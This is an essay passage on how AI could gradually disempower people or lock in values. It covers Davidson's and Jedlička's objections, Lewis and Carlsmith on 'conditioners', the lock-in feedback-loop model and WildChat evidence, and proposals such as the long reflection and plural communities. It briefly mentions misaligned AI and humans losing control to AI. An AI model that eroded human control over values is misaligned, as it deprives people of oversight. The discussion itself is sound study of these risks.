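Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own the machines, so they would receive the income even after wages disappeared. AI might produce most films and books, but people would decide which ones to pay for. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of powerful countries and companies could lose control while honest, superintelligent assistants were warning them. Davidson finds the theory convincing mainly when AI doesn't do what people want, or when a small group of people ends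 up with most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

Ownership protects people only while a government enforces it, though, and AI that produces most of a culture will also influence what its customers like. Owners can keep control on paper but lose it in practice. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say over the money. English kings lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, however, not through inattention. Davidson's conclusion is only partly comforting for someone who owns no shares in AI companies, because he accepts that most people might lose influence while the owners keep theirs.

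Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that such scenarios leave out resistance. He notes that the feedback in them always makes matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without organising. Historically, inventions have provoked movements and countermovements, and he thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to AI they see coming. There was plenty of resistance in 2026, including the mathematicians' letters and the school bans, but many mathematicians kept adopting AI. Resistance makes a steady decline less likely, but we can't infer from it which side will win.

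### Telling drift from progress

Whether people call a change drift or progress often depends on whether they judge it by the values they held before it or after it. The example of slavery has this weakness too, because it assumes that abolition was an improvement, and a planter of 1850 would have said that his country's values were getting worse.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis looked for a standard independent of both sides. He argued that most of the world's moral traditions recognise the same objective morality, which he called the Tao. He thought people could improve a tradition only from within, by showing that one of its rules conflicts with something its defenders consider more fundamental. Lewis compared this to telling a man who likes fairly fresh vegetables that he could grow his own and have them perfectly fresh. He compared rejecting the whole tradition to telling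 the man to eat bricks instead of bread.

Abolition passes Lewis's test. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked Americans what their Declaration of Independence could mean to a slave. He was holding them to a principle they already celebrated. But slaveholders also argued from within the tradition, and quoted the Bible at length. So although the test can rule out some changes as drift, it can't settle a dispute when both sides appeal to the same tradition.

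Lewis also feared that one generation would gain the power to decide what all later ones value. He called the people who would hold this power the conditioners. Teachers had always tried to shape the young, but they passed on a morality they believed applied to themselves as well. The conditioners would stand outside morality. Lewis compared the earlier teachers to grown birds teaching their young to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper raising chickens. The conditioners would have explained away every reason for acting except their own impulses, so only those impulses would guide them.

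Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, asks whether people who align AI are in this position. He finds the resemblance uncomfortable because these people treat values as something engineers can understand and adjust, many of them doubt that morality is objective, and their choices could affect everyone who comes later. Even a worldwide vote would not remove the problem, because the voters would be far fewer than the people who lived with the result. The engineers also cannot avoid choosing, since an AI has to have some goals, and those it would get by default might be disastrous.

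Carlsmith thinks Lewis's worry is real if there is an objective morality. People who had stopped looking for it might shape the future badly. Even if they shaped it well by chance, they would be imposing what they wanted instead of passing on something that they and their successors both had reason to follow. Carlsmith takes the possibility of an objective morality more seriously than many of his colleagues do, but he complains that Lewis never properly faces the possibility that no such morality exists. Lewis wrote as though any influence on the young would then be tyranny. This seems wrong, because a mother who believes that her values are only her own can still give her son reasons, listen to his answers and let him leave home. Lewis's conditioners would differ from her mainly in giving the people they shape no chance to answer.

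There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on either period's values. Very few people who had lived both as slaves and as free people wanted to return to slavery. Slaveholders had confidently said what enslaved people wanted without having been enslaved themselves. Testimony from people who have lived both ways is most useful when they can speak freely and the change hasn't altered what they are able to want, so it would help much less with radical enhancement.

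It also helps if earlier people could have followed the steps that led to the change. A planter in 1750 could have understood the case against slavery, even if he rejected it, but he could not have followed a change in values caused by someone adjusting his grandchildren's brains. Letter writing is harder to classify. If people give it up because their email program drafts every message for them, the change will have happened without an argument. People stopped washing sheets by hand without one too, and convenience was a good enough reason. Because nobody argued for giving up letter writing, it is worth asking people who have tried both, and some may say they miss writing.

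### What users and models learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary conversations with chatbots could lock values in, without a government or a plan. A language model is trained on what people write, repeats their opinions back to them, and is then trained on what they write next. Suppose some users vaguely suspect that nobody minds machine-written letters. When they ask a chatbot trained on their writing, it answers that most people don't mind. They take this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what they wrote themselves, and the next model is trained on the writing of people who are surer than before.

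Qiu and colleagues describe this with a model of one AI and a number of users who are all trying to estimate some quantity. Everyone keeps collecting evidence of their own. The users don't talk to one another, but they learn from the AI, and it learns from them. The group settles on a wrong answer whenever

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Here a trust of 1 means giving someone else's reported belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 on both sides, the product of the three numbers is 0.81, and everyone eventually finds the truth. If trust rises to 0.11 on both sides, the product is 1.21, and they never find it. New evidence still arrives at a steady rate, but the group's confidence in its recycled early guesses grows exponentially and outweighs it.

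In the model, even fairly sceptical people can end up in a feedback loop if they don't realise that their adviser has been taking their views into account. A chatbot with a billion users won't necessarily lead them all astray, because it may give each user very little weight. People also check facts and talk to their friends, which the model leaves out.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from real Reddit debates on four subjects, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's views and the people revised theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four subjects converged near one end, and the average on one subject moved from about the middle to about 0.9. But one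 model played everybody, and nobody received new evidence, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed messages that seemed to come from automated programs, then extracted the concepts that users mentioned. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion and measured how varied these were.

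They expected variety to fall over time, but it fell only among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also expected a sudden change for the worse whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, since the newer version would have learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, they found one at all three switches for which they had data. Other measures mostly agreed for two switches but gave mixed results for the third. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

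Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The drops may not reflect any change in users' values. Users might have raised fewer moral subjects because a new version was better at something else, such as programming, and what people type into a chatbot is a poor guide to what they believe.

If the loop is real, it would affect practices that people think they are preserving. Families might keep sending condolence letters for a century, using models trained on earlier letters, many of them generated by earlier models. The custom would survive, but the language of the letters could stay close to that of the 2020s because few people would be finding new words.

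### Proposals for avoiding both

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take plenty of time to work out what to do with its future, a period supporters call the long reflection. It would delay anything that could permanently settle the future, while people went on arguing, experimenting and living their lives.

Hanson has objected that only something like a world government could stop everyone from acting for so long, and that it might never give up that control. MacAskill's idea of escape velocity strengthens this worry, since the guardians of the reflection would have every opportunity to extend their own term. People would also change in the meantime, because children would grow up among whatever customs the guardians allowed and might reach the conclusions that those customs made seem natural.

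Moral argument is also a practice, with standards that people learn by taking part. If they hand it over to AI, as they might hand over writing letters or proofs, the long reflection could continue for centuries with hardly anyone taking part. Partly for this reason, some alignment researchers, who don't expect moral debate ever to finish, would have AI protect the conditions for human debate and record every change so that people could undo it.

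Another approach is to keep the procedure for changing values fixed but leave the values open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The American constitution works somewhat like this, and slavery shows what can go wrong. Enslaved people had no vote, and three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment. At the start of 1861, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, and nine were enough to block an amendment. Those 15 could have blocked one even in today's union of 50 states.

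That March, Congress went further and approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War made the proposal moot before enough states had ratified it. If an AI had enforced such a clause exactly as Congress intended, it might have lasted forever. The value of a fixed procedure therefore depends on its rules about who takes part and what they may change.

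Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. A society could protect practices for fixed terms too, for example by guaranteeing that schools teach unaided proof for twenty years and then deciding whether to renew the guarantee. This prevents permanent mistakes, but it also lets each generation drop something its children would have wanted.

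The remaining proposal is to have many separate communities, as in Nozick's framework. Suppose every community shares a moral mistake, and each has a 10% chance per century of noticing it. A single world culture would also have a 10% chance. With 20 independent communities, the chance that at least one notices is about 88%, and the others can then learn from it. But this works only if the communities think independently. If all 20 rely on the same AI model, they may all miss the mistake.

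Hanson agrees that many insular groups would restore some of the lost variety, but he thinks this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Separate communities can also each lock in something terrible, and outsiders will be unable to intervene if defence becomes much easier than attack. Slaveholders, for example, asked for this kind of freedom from outside interference. Such a world would need at least a rule that people can leave and somebody strong enough to enforce it, which brings back part of the problem with a world government.

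### Old practices that keep values open

Preserving practices is different from locking in values, and sometimes preserving a practice helps values change. The campaign against the British slave trade drew heavily on old practices. Quakers discussed the trade at meetings they had held for generations. Clergymen preached about it, and people wrote letters, formed local committees and sent hundreds of petitions to Parliament. If an earlier government had abolished petitions because officials could measure public opinion more efficiently, slavery might have lasted longer.

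An AI that helps keep practices such as petitioning alive can make it easier for values to change. Its designers don't have to know what people will decide. The first petitioners didn't know that people would one day petition against the slave trade. Nonpolitical practices can help too. People who write their own letters may notice that a customary phrase no longer fits what they feel, and mathematicians who still find proofs for themselves can dispute a machine's assessment of which questions matter.

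Abandoning practices can also lock values in. If everyone asks one AI system for moral advice, people will have abandoned many old customs, and nobody may still be in the habit of disagreeing. The world culture Hanson describes is a milder case, since it has grown more uniform by changing quickly.

Some old practices lock values in. The Inquisition, for example, was a long-established institution whose purpose was to stop people from changing their minds. A practice keeps values open if newcomers can join it, disagree with its experienced members and leave without being punished. A family that writes its own letters may also fail this test if the daughters have to write them all and nobody listens to complaints.

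How widely a practice is protected also matters. If 5% of people keep writing letters by hand, the rest can see what it is like and go back to it. A law requiring everyone to write by hand would result in more handwritten letters, but people would have fewer ways to find out whether writing by hand was the right choice.
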